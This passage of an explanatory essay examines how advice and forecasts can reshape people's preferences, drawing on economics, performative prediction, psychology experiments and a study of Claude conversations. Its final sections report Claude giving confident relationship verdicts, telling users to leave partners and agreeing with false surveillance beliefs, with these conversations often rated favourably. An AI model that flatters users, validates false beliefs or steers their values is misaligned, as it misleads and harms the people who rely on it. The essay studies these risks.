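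A defender of the theory could reply that people break up many large decisions into smaller steps. Couples live together before they marry, and a firm may send someone abroad for three months before she sells her house. This helps, but the couple must still decide whether to marry, and some decisions, such as having a child, can't be tried first. The table also shows that circles are possible, but not that they are common. In the simple model, tastes depend only on the last situation, whereas a real person might remember the city well enough to become suspicious at the third move.

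The assumption that people end up with the same preferences wherever they start is also doubtful over a whole life. Day (1986) remarks in *A Note on Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* that economists could safely leave the effects of experience to psychologists if people's behaviour settled quickly enough and their long-run demand looked as though it came from fixed preferences. But someone who grew up in a village and someone who grew up in a capital may want different lives at sixty, even if they have had the same income for decades. Von Weizsäcker discusses this possibility in his lecture and calls the result "psychic provincialism", in which people look for improvements close to their current way of life, find none, and stay as they are, although they would have come to prefer something more different.

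### How far could an adviser lead someone?

In the lecture, von Weizsäcker also says that a helper who understood the person's situation better than she did might persuade her to move in small improving steps towards the better life. She would have to borrow money, because the route at first costs more than her budget allows, and repay the loan once she could afford to. He compares this to a doctor who advises a patient to change her life to become healthier, and adds that people may not ask for such advice or follow it.

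Such an adviser would have a lot of freedom. After 9 concerts and 4 hikes, Ines would agree to 14 and 3, and then to 29 and 2. Four steps would have turned her from a hiker into a concertgoer, though at the start she would have firmly refused that final mix. The adviser could instead have suggested 2 concerts and 29 hikes, which she would have accepted at once. The quasi-utility ranks the two mixes equally because multiplying concerts by hikes gives 58 in both cases. The adviser would therefore decide whether Ines stayed a hiker or became a concertgoer, and she would approve of every step even if the adviser earned a commission from concert halls.

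But the adviser could not lead her just anywhere. Each step has to be an improvement by the tastes she has at the time, so the adviser must keep offering her more. On the way to 29 concerts and 2 hikes, she gives up 6 hikes but gains 27 concerts. If Ines had no money or free evenings to spare, the adviser might have nothing to offer that she would accept. No series of approved steps could take her to a mix whose product was below 16.

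These limits hold only as long as Ines's tastes depend on what she is used to, but a chatbot can also change them by talking to her. Suppose it convinces her that only hikes matter. She will then trade 29 concerts and 2 hikes for 1 concert and 3 hikes. If it next convinces her that only concerts matter, she will trade those for 2 concerts and 1 hike. She has approved of both changes, yet she has as many concerts as she had at the beginning and seven fewer hikes.

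Von Weizsäcker extends his theory to social influence. He argues that people tend to imitate other people's tastes, and he treats this as another case of favouring the status quo. His book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) has a chapter on imitation and advertising. But the theorem does not cover an adviser who can talk someone into a taste and out of it again while her situation stays the same.

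### Who judges that the end is better?

If small steps can lead Ines to a mix that she refuses today, we still need a reason to call it an improvement. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, one of two comments published with the 2014 article, Vanberg questions whether the Improvement Axiom supplies that reason. He finds the axiom plausible for someone who learns to enjoy playing the piano, but much less so for drinking and smoking. A man may prefer two cigarettes a day to one, and three to two, without ever having wanted to become a heavy smoker. He gives up some of his health each time, but because he accepts the exchange, the steps still form an improvement sequence.

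Vanberg also points out that the axiom introduces a new kind of preference. Elsewhere in the theory, people compare one situation with another, but the axiom has them compare whole routes. The economist then infers from their supposed choice of a route that its end is better. That judgement is the economist's, since the person at the start does not share it.

This could justify paternalism, which von Weizsäcker would not welcome. If the quasi-utility measures what is truly better for Ines, she is mistaken to refuse to go straight to 9 concerts and 4 hikes, and an official might as well impose the change on her, as a parent makes a child practise the piano. Vanberg contrasts this approach with another kind of individualism, in which what matters is that people choose for themselves. Someone who takes that view does not need a correct ranking, so it makes no difference to them whether preferences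 favour the status quo.

An adviser that took Vanberg's point seriously would consider whether Ines had chosen the route. She approves of each step, but she has not chosen the route if only the adviser knows where it leads. The adviser could show her all four steps in advance and ask whether she wants to follow them to a life she would refuse today. Von Weizsäcker's axiom implies that she should say yes. She might well say no, and then her later delight in concerts would not show that the axiom holds for her.

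Some economists would instead ask Ines which tastes she would like to have. Becker and Amartya Sen have both written about such preferences over preferences, or meta-preferences. Von Weizsäcker objects that this approach assumes fixed meta-preferences, just as economists used to assume fixed preferences. If a year of concerts also changes what sort of person Ines wants to be, her meta-preferences are not a fixed standard either. But he still has to rely on meta-preferences to some extent. In the 2005 paper he concedes that welfare economics needs some way to compare lives led with different preferences, and he presents the Improvement Axiom as an attempt to keep this to a minimum.

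Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences*, compare the outcomes of policies directly, assuming either that one scale can measure satisfaction under different tastes or that people have some kind of meta-preference. If a city builds cycle lanes and its residents come to enjoy cycling, the lanes are worth more than an economist would calculate by holding tastes fixed. A policy can also weaken a useful motive. They cite a study in which a carbon price of £19 a tonne on food reduced people's own willingness to protect the environment so much that the price would have to rise by as much as £48 to compensate.

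This approach can handle a marriage or an emigration, since it does not require a series of small steps between the options. But somebody has to supply the scale. An adviser judged on that scale would also get credit for making its clients easier to please, just as the city gets credit for its new cyclists. Mattauch and colleagues say they do not want governments to undermine people's freedom to form their own aims. They argue that policies change preferences whether we like it or not, and that ignoring these changes leads to worse policies.

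Some of these benefits can be checked without relying on anyone's tastes. Emissions can be compared with a national target, and people who walk and cycle more may be healthier whether or not they enjoy it. An adviser that recommended a change of diet could likewise point to its client's blood pressure. If it had turned Ines from a hiker into a concertgoer, it could show that she was getting less exercise, but not whether the music made up for the lost exercise.

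## How can a prediction about someone's life make itself come true?

An adviser who suggests that Ines start going to concerts is also predicting that she will be glad she did. Most advice on how to live contains a forecast like this, such as "you will be happier if you move". A forecast can affect what happens, so whether it comes true is an imperfect test of the adviser, even if it seems a natural one. Someone who expects to love a new town may join its clubs, put up with its poor bus service and end up loving it, whereas with lower expectations they might have stayed indoors and left within months.

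*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives four conditions for a prophecy to fulfil itself. Somebody must find the prediction credible and act on it, the outcome must be sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome must then occur. Mertens adds that a prophecy can fulfil itself without changing the outcome, by changing only how it comes about. Without the forecast, the newcomer might still have come to love the town, through her neighbours instead of its clubs. The forecast is correct either way, so we can't tell from its accuracy how much it contributed.

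### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecast can also make itself false. A navigation app that names the fastest route may send so many drivers down it that another route becomes faster. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from effects like these that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for the effect of the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election forecasts, which may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Suppose an adviser tells Jonas, another invented client, how he will rate a new job in a year, from 0 to 10. Call the forecast p and the rating it leads him to give R(p). The forecast is correct if p = R(p), and p is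 then called a fixed point of R.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses a drawing to present Simon's proof that a self-confirming forecast exists. The drawing is a square with forecasts along the bottom, ratings up the side, and a diagonal line where the two are equal.

1. If the adviser forecasts 0, Jonas cannot give a rating below 0, so the curve R starts on the diagonal or above it.
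2. If the adviser forecasts 10, he cannot give a rating above 10, so the curve ends on the diagonal or below it.
3. If the curve is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point comes true after Jonas has heard it.

If a person's rating doesn't change continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose Jonas would rate the job 8 after hearing a forecast below 5, because it would pleasantly surprise him, and 3 after hearing a forecast of 5 or more, because it would disappoint him. Every forecast would then be wrong. If his rating instead fell steadily from 8 to 3 as the forecast rose from 4 to 6, a forecast of about 5.1 would be correct.

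More than one forecast may also be correct. If Jonas always gave whatever rating he had been led to expect, any forecast would come true, and the adviser could determine his rating by choosing which forecast to give.

A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Jordan (1980) adds in *On the predictability of economic events* that when the economy itself is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

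### Two exact forecasts

Suppose Jonas is choosing between a theatre company and a job in a library, and his rating after a year in either is

*r = a + b·p*

Here a is the rating he would give without a forecast, and b is how many points each point of the forecast adds to his rating. The forecast is accurate when r = p, which gives p = a / (1 − b).

| | Rating with no forecast (a) | Points added per point of forecast (b) | Accurate forecast |
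|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 3 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Library | 5 | 0.2 | 6.25 |

Both forecasts are exact, since 3 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 7.5 and 5 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 6.25. An honest adviser would report these numbers, and Jonas would join the theatre and rate it 7.5 a year later. But without a forecast, he would have rated the library two points above the theatre.

We can't tell from the equation which job is better for him, because b could stand for any of three things, all of which would look the same in the adviser's records. Perhaps actors who arrive confident audition for bigger parts and make friends faster. In that case the forecast would have made the job itself better, and the extra 4.5 points would be as real as points from a pay rise. The forecast may instead have led Jonas to care more about applause, which would be a preference shift. Or perhaps he is no happier and simply remembers the number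 he was given.

The reversal also depends on how forecasts affect ratings. In this example, any forecast above zero raises the rating. If a forecast instead pulled the rating towards itself, Jonas would rate a job above his own baseline m only if the forecast was above m, and the equation would be r = m + b·(p − m). As long as b is less than 1, the only accurate forecast would be m, so an accurate adviser would rank the two jobs as Jonas would have ranked them without any forecast. Accuracy would then be a good safeguard. Whether it is one in practice depends on how people respond to forecasts, which we can learn only by studying people.

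### Retraining until the forecasts fit

Machine-learning researchers had mostly assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in the paper that introduced performative prediction. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people would generate if that model were in use. D is the *distribution map*. A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

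*PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))*

When the data change, developers usually retrain the model on the new data and release the new version. Suppose an adviser's developers do this with theatre clients like Jonas. The first clients hear no forecast and give a rating of 3, so the first model forecasts 3. Clients who hear that forecast give 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8, so the next model forecasts 4.8. The next two forecasts are 5.88 and 6.53, and later ones continue to approach 7.5. The developers raise clients' expectations without intending to, because in each round they are only correcting the previous model's error.

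At 7.5 the process stops, because the model is performatively stable. It has the lowest error of any model on the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε < γ / β*

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe how the developers measure error. The larger γ is, the more steeply error rises as a model moves away from the best fit. The larger β is, the more a change in the data can shift that best fit. In words, people must react to a new model weakly enough that each round of retraining moves the best fit by less than the last. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

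If the developers measure error by squaring the difference between forecast and rating, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. For the theatre ε is 0.6, and the gap to 7.5 does shrink, from 4.5 to 2.7 to 1.62. The condition fails for Jonas, who is easily disappointed and whose rating falls by 2.5 points for each point of forecast between 4 and 6. Starting from a forecast of 5, retraining gives 5.5, 4.25 and 7.4, then alternates between 3 and 8 for ever. It never reaches the correct forecast of 5.1.

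### Learning and steering

A stable model need not be the most accurate one. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error of all models when we judge each on the data its own use would produce. In Jonas's case, the stable forecasts are optimal because they are exact, but a stable forecast may not be optimal when no forecast can be exact.

Suppose an adviser tells newcomers to a town how likely they are to be living there in a year. If the adviser says they have no chance of staying, 20% stay. If the adviser says they are certain to stay, 80% do, and the share who stay rises evenly for forecasts in between. For each newcomer, we square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting staying as 1 and leaving as 0.

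| Forecast | Share who stay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Retraining leads from any starting point to the only stable forecast, 50%, which is also the worst forecast the adviser could make. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that this can happen, by constructing a problem in which retraining leads to the model with the highest performative risk whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. In the town, ε is 0.6 and those limits are 0.5 and 1.

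A forecast of 100% has a lower error even though one newcomer in five proves it wrong, because it makes the newcomers more alike and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate this effect from ordinary accuracy. If a model θ replaces a model φ, its performative risk is

*PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]*

The term before the brackets is the new model's error on people as they are under the old model, and a developer reduces it by learning about them. The term in brackets is the change in error that comes from changing the people, which is steering. When the adviser switches from 50% to 100%, the first term is 0.50, because half of the existing newcomers left. Steering then reduces the error by 0.30, to 0.20.

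A developer who compared the two forecasts on existing records would reject the 100% forecast because its error there is twice as large. If the developer tried it on new clients instead, the error would fall by a fifth, and the developer might keep the forecast without knowing why the error fell. A forecast of 0% would do equally well, so an adviser that fills the town and one that empties it would get the same score.

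We cannot learn any of this from the records at the stable point. When the adviser forecasts 50%, half of the newcomers stay, and no other forecast would fit those newcomers better. But all of them heard 50%, so the records do not show how people would respond to a different forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing we hear challenges what we believe. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that we can check whether a model is stable using data collected while it is in use, but to check whether it is optimal we have to know how every other model would perform in use. Similarly, an adviser that always recommends the theatre learns nothing about the library, so a fair test has to include options that it would not recommend.

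Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of how far a company can steer people, called performative power. It is the largest average change that the company could cause in people's data through any action open to it. A company with no such power cannot steer people, so it can succeed only by learning. In a simple economic model, personalised predictions increase this power, while competition between just two companies with interchangeable services removes it. A chatbot's forecasts about someone's life are highly personal, but it is less clear whether people treat chatbots as interchangeable.

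### OkCupid's false match scores

In 2014 the dating site OkCupid tested whether its predictions were self-fulfilling. The site calculates a match percentage for any two users from their answers to a series of questions. Its co-founder Rudder (2014) wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that this percentage predicted very well how people got on, but he wondered whether it worked only because the site told users it did.

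OkCupid therefore showed some pairs a false percentage, and told them the correct one after the experiment. It counted four messages between two people as a conversation. CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014) gives the share of first messages that led to one:

| | Shown a 30% match | Shown a 90% match |
|---|---|---|
| Real match of 30% | 10% | 17% |
| Real match of 90% | 16% | 20% |

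Among poorly matched pairs, a false score of 90% raised the share from 10% to 17%. A good match that nobody knew about raised it slightly less, from 10% to 16%. Well-matched pairs still did better than poorly matched ones, whichever score they saw.

A site could easily deceive itself about its scores. Suppose it ignored the questions and tossed a coin to decide whether to show each pair 90% or 30%, and that poorly matched and well-matched pairs sent equal numbers of first messages. On these figures, about 18.5% of first messages would lead to a conversation among pairs shown 90%, and 13% among pairs shown 30%. In the site's records, the scores would appear to predict compatibility, although they contained no information about it.

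Exchanging four messages is far from having a relationship, and Wade (2014), in *Does Homogamy Matter*, limits the finding to those messages. People who trusted the score may have kept writing to someone dull because they expected the conversation to improve. Rudder reports a similar pattern in how often pairs exchanged contact details, though with noisier data. Neither result shows that anybody's taste in partners changed. The users acted on false information, so the experiment shows a forecast partly fulfilling itself but not self-confirming advice.

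### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A forecast can also come true in a way that harms the person it concerns. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months, and gives the treatment only to patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer receive it. But they are the patients it would help, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

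To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in the slow-growing cases.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Medical researchers often score such models by the AUC, which is how often the model gives a randomly chosen survivor better prospects than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though twenty more patients have died within six months. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than before.

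Van Amsterdam and colleagues used theory and simulations rather than patient data. In their simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC even when the treatment's effects were not unusually large. Some evidence also comes from real patients. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, cite medical research in which self-fulfilling predictions influenced resuscitation decisions and, through them, survival.

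A useful prediction can also look wrong because people acted on it. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, more of those pupils graduate and the predictions look less accurate. A district that judged its model by accuracy might then abandon it, even though it had helped pupils graduate.

A different measure, calibration, would reveal the problem in the hospital. A model is calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. The cancer model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance, and now only 20% of them survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for simple cases like this one, that a model can stay calibrated after it is introduced only if it changed no treatments or changed only treatments that made no difference. A loss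 of calibration is therefore a sign that the model has affected patients, for better or worse.

But the alarm would stop if the hospital retrained the model. The new version would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, the hospital would keep refusing them radiotherapy, and 20% of them would survive. The model would be calibrated and performatively stable, and the hospital's new records would contain no evidence that these patients could have done better.

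*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a rule could stay in place after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The article points out that ECMO may improve enough to help some of these patients, but the hospital would not notice because it never gives them the treatment.

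Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This would reveal the harm in the cancer example, because the model cannot change what counts as being alive after six months. Jonas's adviser has no such independent outcome to be tested against. A trial could show that its forecasts raise clients' ratings of the theatre, but not whether they do so by improving clients' lives or by changing the standard clients use to rate it.

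### What the framework leaves out

Research on performative prediction has grown quickly. Fybish and Susnjak review 84 works, many of them on methods for finding stable or optimal models. Optimal models are hard to find mainly because developers rarely know the distribution map and have to estimate it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. They also warn that, in the worst case, a model's existing users deceptively fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

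Some researchers include the forecast itself among the inputs a model uses to predict the outcome, so the model can compare the likely results of different forecasts before making one. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) reports that this could greatly improve accuracy, but that the results depended heavily on the rule for choosing among the forecasts. For the theatre, a rule that aimed for accuracy would choose 7.5, while one that aimed for the highest rating would choose 10, and Jonas would then give the theatre a 9. The forecast of 10 would be wrong, but he would report being more satisfied than he would have been with the accurate forecast.

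*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) addresses this tension between forecasting accurately and steering people towards good outcomes. It shows that, when forecasts affect only the outcome and not the other facts about a person, a single predictor can supply the best decision for each of many objectives. This is useful if people disagree about what to aim for, but somebody still has to choose the objective.

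The distribution map also shows only that people's outcomes change, not why. A forecast that gave Jonas confidence and one that taught him to crave applause could have the same map, so the basic theory cannot distinguish a preference shift from better information or better circumstances. Self-confirming advice depends on that distinction. The theory also assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. Several extensions relax this assumption, which matters for clients who consult the same adviser for years.

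Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also acknowledge that the theory does not adequately capture what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. Classifying people can change them, and the changes can then alter the categories, which the theory takes as given. If an adviser calls enough of its clients "small-town people", some may start to fit the description, and what it means to be a small-town person may change as a result.

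Above all, performative risk measures how wrong a prediction is, not how well the person it describes fares. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay. A default costs the bank money and impoverishes the borrower, but developers do not usually count the borrower's loss when they train the model. They could, since the mathematics lets them score many outcomes besides error. For a borrower, they might use income or debt. For Jonas, they would have to decide which of his possible ratings to use for a year in the theatre: 3 after no forecast, 7.5 after an accurate one or 9 after an extravagant one.

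## Does advice change what people want?

The examples assume that Mira's and Jonas's ratings move by whole points in a year. Whether real people's ratings do the same is a question for experiments. Psychologists have run relevant experiments since the 1950s, mostly about small things such as household goods and television programmes, and researchers have recently begun to study AI advice directly. In all of these studies, a changed answer may reflect a preference shift, a new belief or a different use of the scale.

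### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm published an experiment in which women rated household appliances, chose between two that they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. On average, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) lists later versions that used music albums, political candidates and jobs, and others that tested four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Psychologists usually explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions don't fit their preferences. Someone who has given up a good toaster can reduce that discomfort by deciding that the toaster was worse than they had thought.

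Mira's case has the same form. If the act of choosing between two options that people rated equally is enough to make them rate one above the other, an adviser changes what its clients want whenever it gets them to choose.

But the experiment has a flaw, which Chen and Risen described in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010). Suppose a woman always likes a print of a harbour 6 out of 10 and a print of a forest 8, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. One time in nine, she will rate both prints 7. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose, and she takes the forest because she likes it more. When she rates the prints again, her ratings will average 6 for the harbour and 8 for the forest. The forest seems to have gained a point and the harbour to have lost one, although her preferences have not changed.

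If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which print counted as chosen, errors like these would have cancelled out. But the woman chose for herself, and her choice sorted the prints by how much she really liked them, which her first ratings had not done.

Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times, with ten imaginary people rating 80 items. Nobody's true preferences changed, yet the ratings of chosen and rejected items moved apart after hard choices, and hardly at all after easy ones. Psychologists had taken this contrast as a sign of dissonance, since nobody feels uncomfortable about choosing something they like over something they dislike. Selection explains it equally well, because when the first ratings are far apart, we already know which item the person prefers and learn little more from the choice.

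An adviser's records could mislead in the same way. Suppose a thousand clients rate the promotion and the town 6 each, and the adviser recommends the promotion to all of them. Some lean towards the town despite their equal ratings, and they ignore the advice. The clients who take the promotion are then mostly people who already preferred it, so they would rate it above the town a year later even if their preferences had not changed.

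Chen and Risen tested their argument by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. The later choice could not have changed these ratings, but the gap still appeared. Other researchers have since used this order as a control. They measure the gap when the choice comes last, subtract it from the gap when the choice comes between the two ratings, and count only what remains as an effect of choosing.

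In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) tested whether making a choice changes people's preferences even when the choice could not reflect their existing ones. They told people that the names of two holiday destinations would appear too briefly to read, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed only meaningless symbols. People still rated a destination higher after the researchers told them that they had picked it, but not when a computer had picked it for them.

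An adviser might change clients' tastes more if it left them feeling they had decided for themselves than if it decided for them. This is a guess based on an experiment in which the computer was not an adviser and had no reasons to offer.

Studies that avoid the flaw have mostly found that choosing changes preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 such studies in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* and found an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which psychologists would call small to medium.

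Evidence is mixed on how long a choice changes people's preferences. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two early experiments. In one, ratings of books were as far apart half an hour after the choice as they were immediately after it. In the other, by Elaine Walster, people chose between jobs. Their ratings did not change at first. After four minutes they had come to like the rejected job more, after fifteen they preferred the one they had chosen, and after ninety their ratings had returned to where they started. Both experiments had the flaw that Chen and Risen found, but selection should produce about the same gap at every delay, so the swings in Walster's results must come from real changes in preference or from chance.

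A later experiment found a much longer-lasting effect. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to make hypothetical choices between holiday destinations, and to rate the destinations again two and a half to three years later. The change in ratings persisted, but only for choices people had made themselves, and their earlier preferences could not explain it. This is good evidence of a lasting but modest shift in preferences about where to go on holiday.

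### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them that photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the one they had turned down instead.

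People noticed at the time in about 13% of those rounds. Including everyone who said later that they had suspected something, the figure is no more than 26%. In the other rounds, people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. One participant said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers call this choice blindness.

Few people care much which of two strangers they find prettier, and some participants may have been too polite to object. Two later experiments dealt with more important matters. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral opinions, then used a hidden adhesive patch on the clipboard to reverse the wording of two statements they had already answered. When the experimenter read the answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own. Many then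 argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tested whether such mistakes last. They secretly moved some of the participants' answers on political issues to the opposite side, and participants corrected only about half of the changes. A week later, participants' opinions had shifted towards the false answers, and considerably further if the researchers had asked them to explain those answers. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same results.

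A chatbot that keeps notes on its clients could do something similar by accident. Suppose it wrongly records that Mira cares most about quiet, and a month later asks her why quiet matters to her. She may think of good reasons and end up caring more about it.

These experiments also make it harder to rely on Bruckner's test, which presumes in favour of a preference if the person would endorse it on reflection. People can reflect fluently and sincerely on a preference they never had, so even if Mira explains well why she loves the town, her explanation doesn't show that she does.

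### False star ratings

Of Jonas's two equations, accuracy was a safeguard only in the one where forecasts pulled ratings towards themselves. In the other, forecasts always raised ratings. Experiments with recommendation software, which predicts how many stars a viewer will give a programme, offer some evidence about which equation is closer to the truth.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three of these experiments. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. The experimenters showed most of them a made-up prediction of how they would rate it. The table gives the average rating in each group.

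| | Prediction of 1.5 stars | Prediction of 4.5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Shown after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Shown before, from software "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average of 3.22.

The prediction shifted people's ratings about as much when they saw it after the episode as when they saw it before. A number seen after the episode cannot have changed how much they laughed, so it probably influenced how they chose a rating. When the experimenters described the software as tentative, the gap in ratings shrank to a quarter of a star, which could easily be chance, so people were not simply copying the last number they had seen.

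In the second experiment, real software predicted each person's rating from their earlier ones, and the experimenters raised some predictions by 1.5 stars and lowered others by as much. Viewers' own ratings rose with the raised predictions and fell with the lowered ones. Relative to the software's prediction, viewers who saw it unaltered gave about the same ratings as those who saw no prediction. The third experiment used jokes, and each star of error in the prediction moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars.

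These results favour the equation in which ratings move towards the forecast, with b about 0.35. Accuracy therefore seems a reasonable safeguard against steering for television and jokes. It may be a poorer one for jobs, because a forecast can change how a job goes but not what happens in an episode.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews these experiments and others the team ran afterwards. In a later experiment, people bid to buy songs, because they might have answered carelessly if nothing depended on the answer. Each extra star in the predicted rating raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

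Another experiment replaced the predicted star ratings with a plain list of recommended items, and the effect disappeared. Saying only "Take the promotion" is more like giving the list, while saying "You'd give it a 9" is more like showing the stars. If the result carries over to larger decisions, the forecast would affect Mira's later rating more than the recommendation would. Adomavicius and colleagues add that researchers have hardly studied whether the effect lasts even a day.

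### Who decides what matters

None of these experiments involved advice about how to live, but a large observational study did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

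Anthropic, where two of the authors work, illustrates the risk to value judgements with the example of someone wondering whether to leave a job. After talking to Claude, the person starts to give more weight to titles and pay than to the creative fulfilment they actually care about. Much the same happened to the Mira who took the promotion, except that her weights were changed by her year in the job rather than by the chatbot.

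The classifier rated how far people were handing over such judgements:

| Potential for distorted value judgements | Frequency | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 in 70 conversations | Sometimes asks Claude's opinion about values, but decides alone |
| Moderate | 1 in 210 | Regularly asks Claude to judge right and wrong |
| Severe | 1 in 2,100 | Systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |

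Out of 100 million conversations a day, a round number that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 would be severe cases. All three kinds of risk were concentrated in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

In a typical severe case, someone repeatedly asked whether their partner was manipulative or whether they were in the wrong themselves. Claude gave confident verdicts, called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told the person to leave. It seldom asked what the person wanted from a relationship. The person rarely objected. Almost everyone in this group had asked for the verdicts, so Claude was rarely pressing its values on reluctant users.

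The table shows only potential distortion, because the researchers could see what Claude said but usually not what people had valued beforehand or what they did afterwards. They therefore also searched the conversations for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret. They found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They found no case in which someone's value judgements had become distorted.

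That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it would have missed anyone who had second thoughts a month later. More importantly, regret suggests that a person still judges the advice by their earlier values. Someone who completely adopts Claude's values has no reason to regret it and would look like any other satisfied user, so the search would miss cases where self-confirming advice had succeeded.

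### Approval and regret

To see whether people liked having Claude judge for them, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or taken on value judgements that were not theirs. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back upset. A common complaint was "it wasn't me". The low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected, since the classifier often identified them by the person's regret. We cannot use these ratings to estimate how many people regret following Claude's advice.

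People who had adopted false beliefs were the exception. They rated the conversations above average, and most expressed no regret, even though some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of these beliefs. Some believed, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude had agreed.

Like the Mira who believed the rumour about the town's employer, they were mistaken about the facts. If false beliefs can keep approval high after the damage is done, changed values presumably can too, but the study offers no direct evidence of that.

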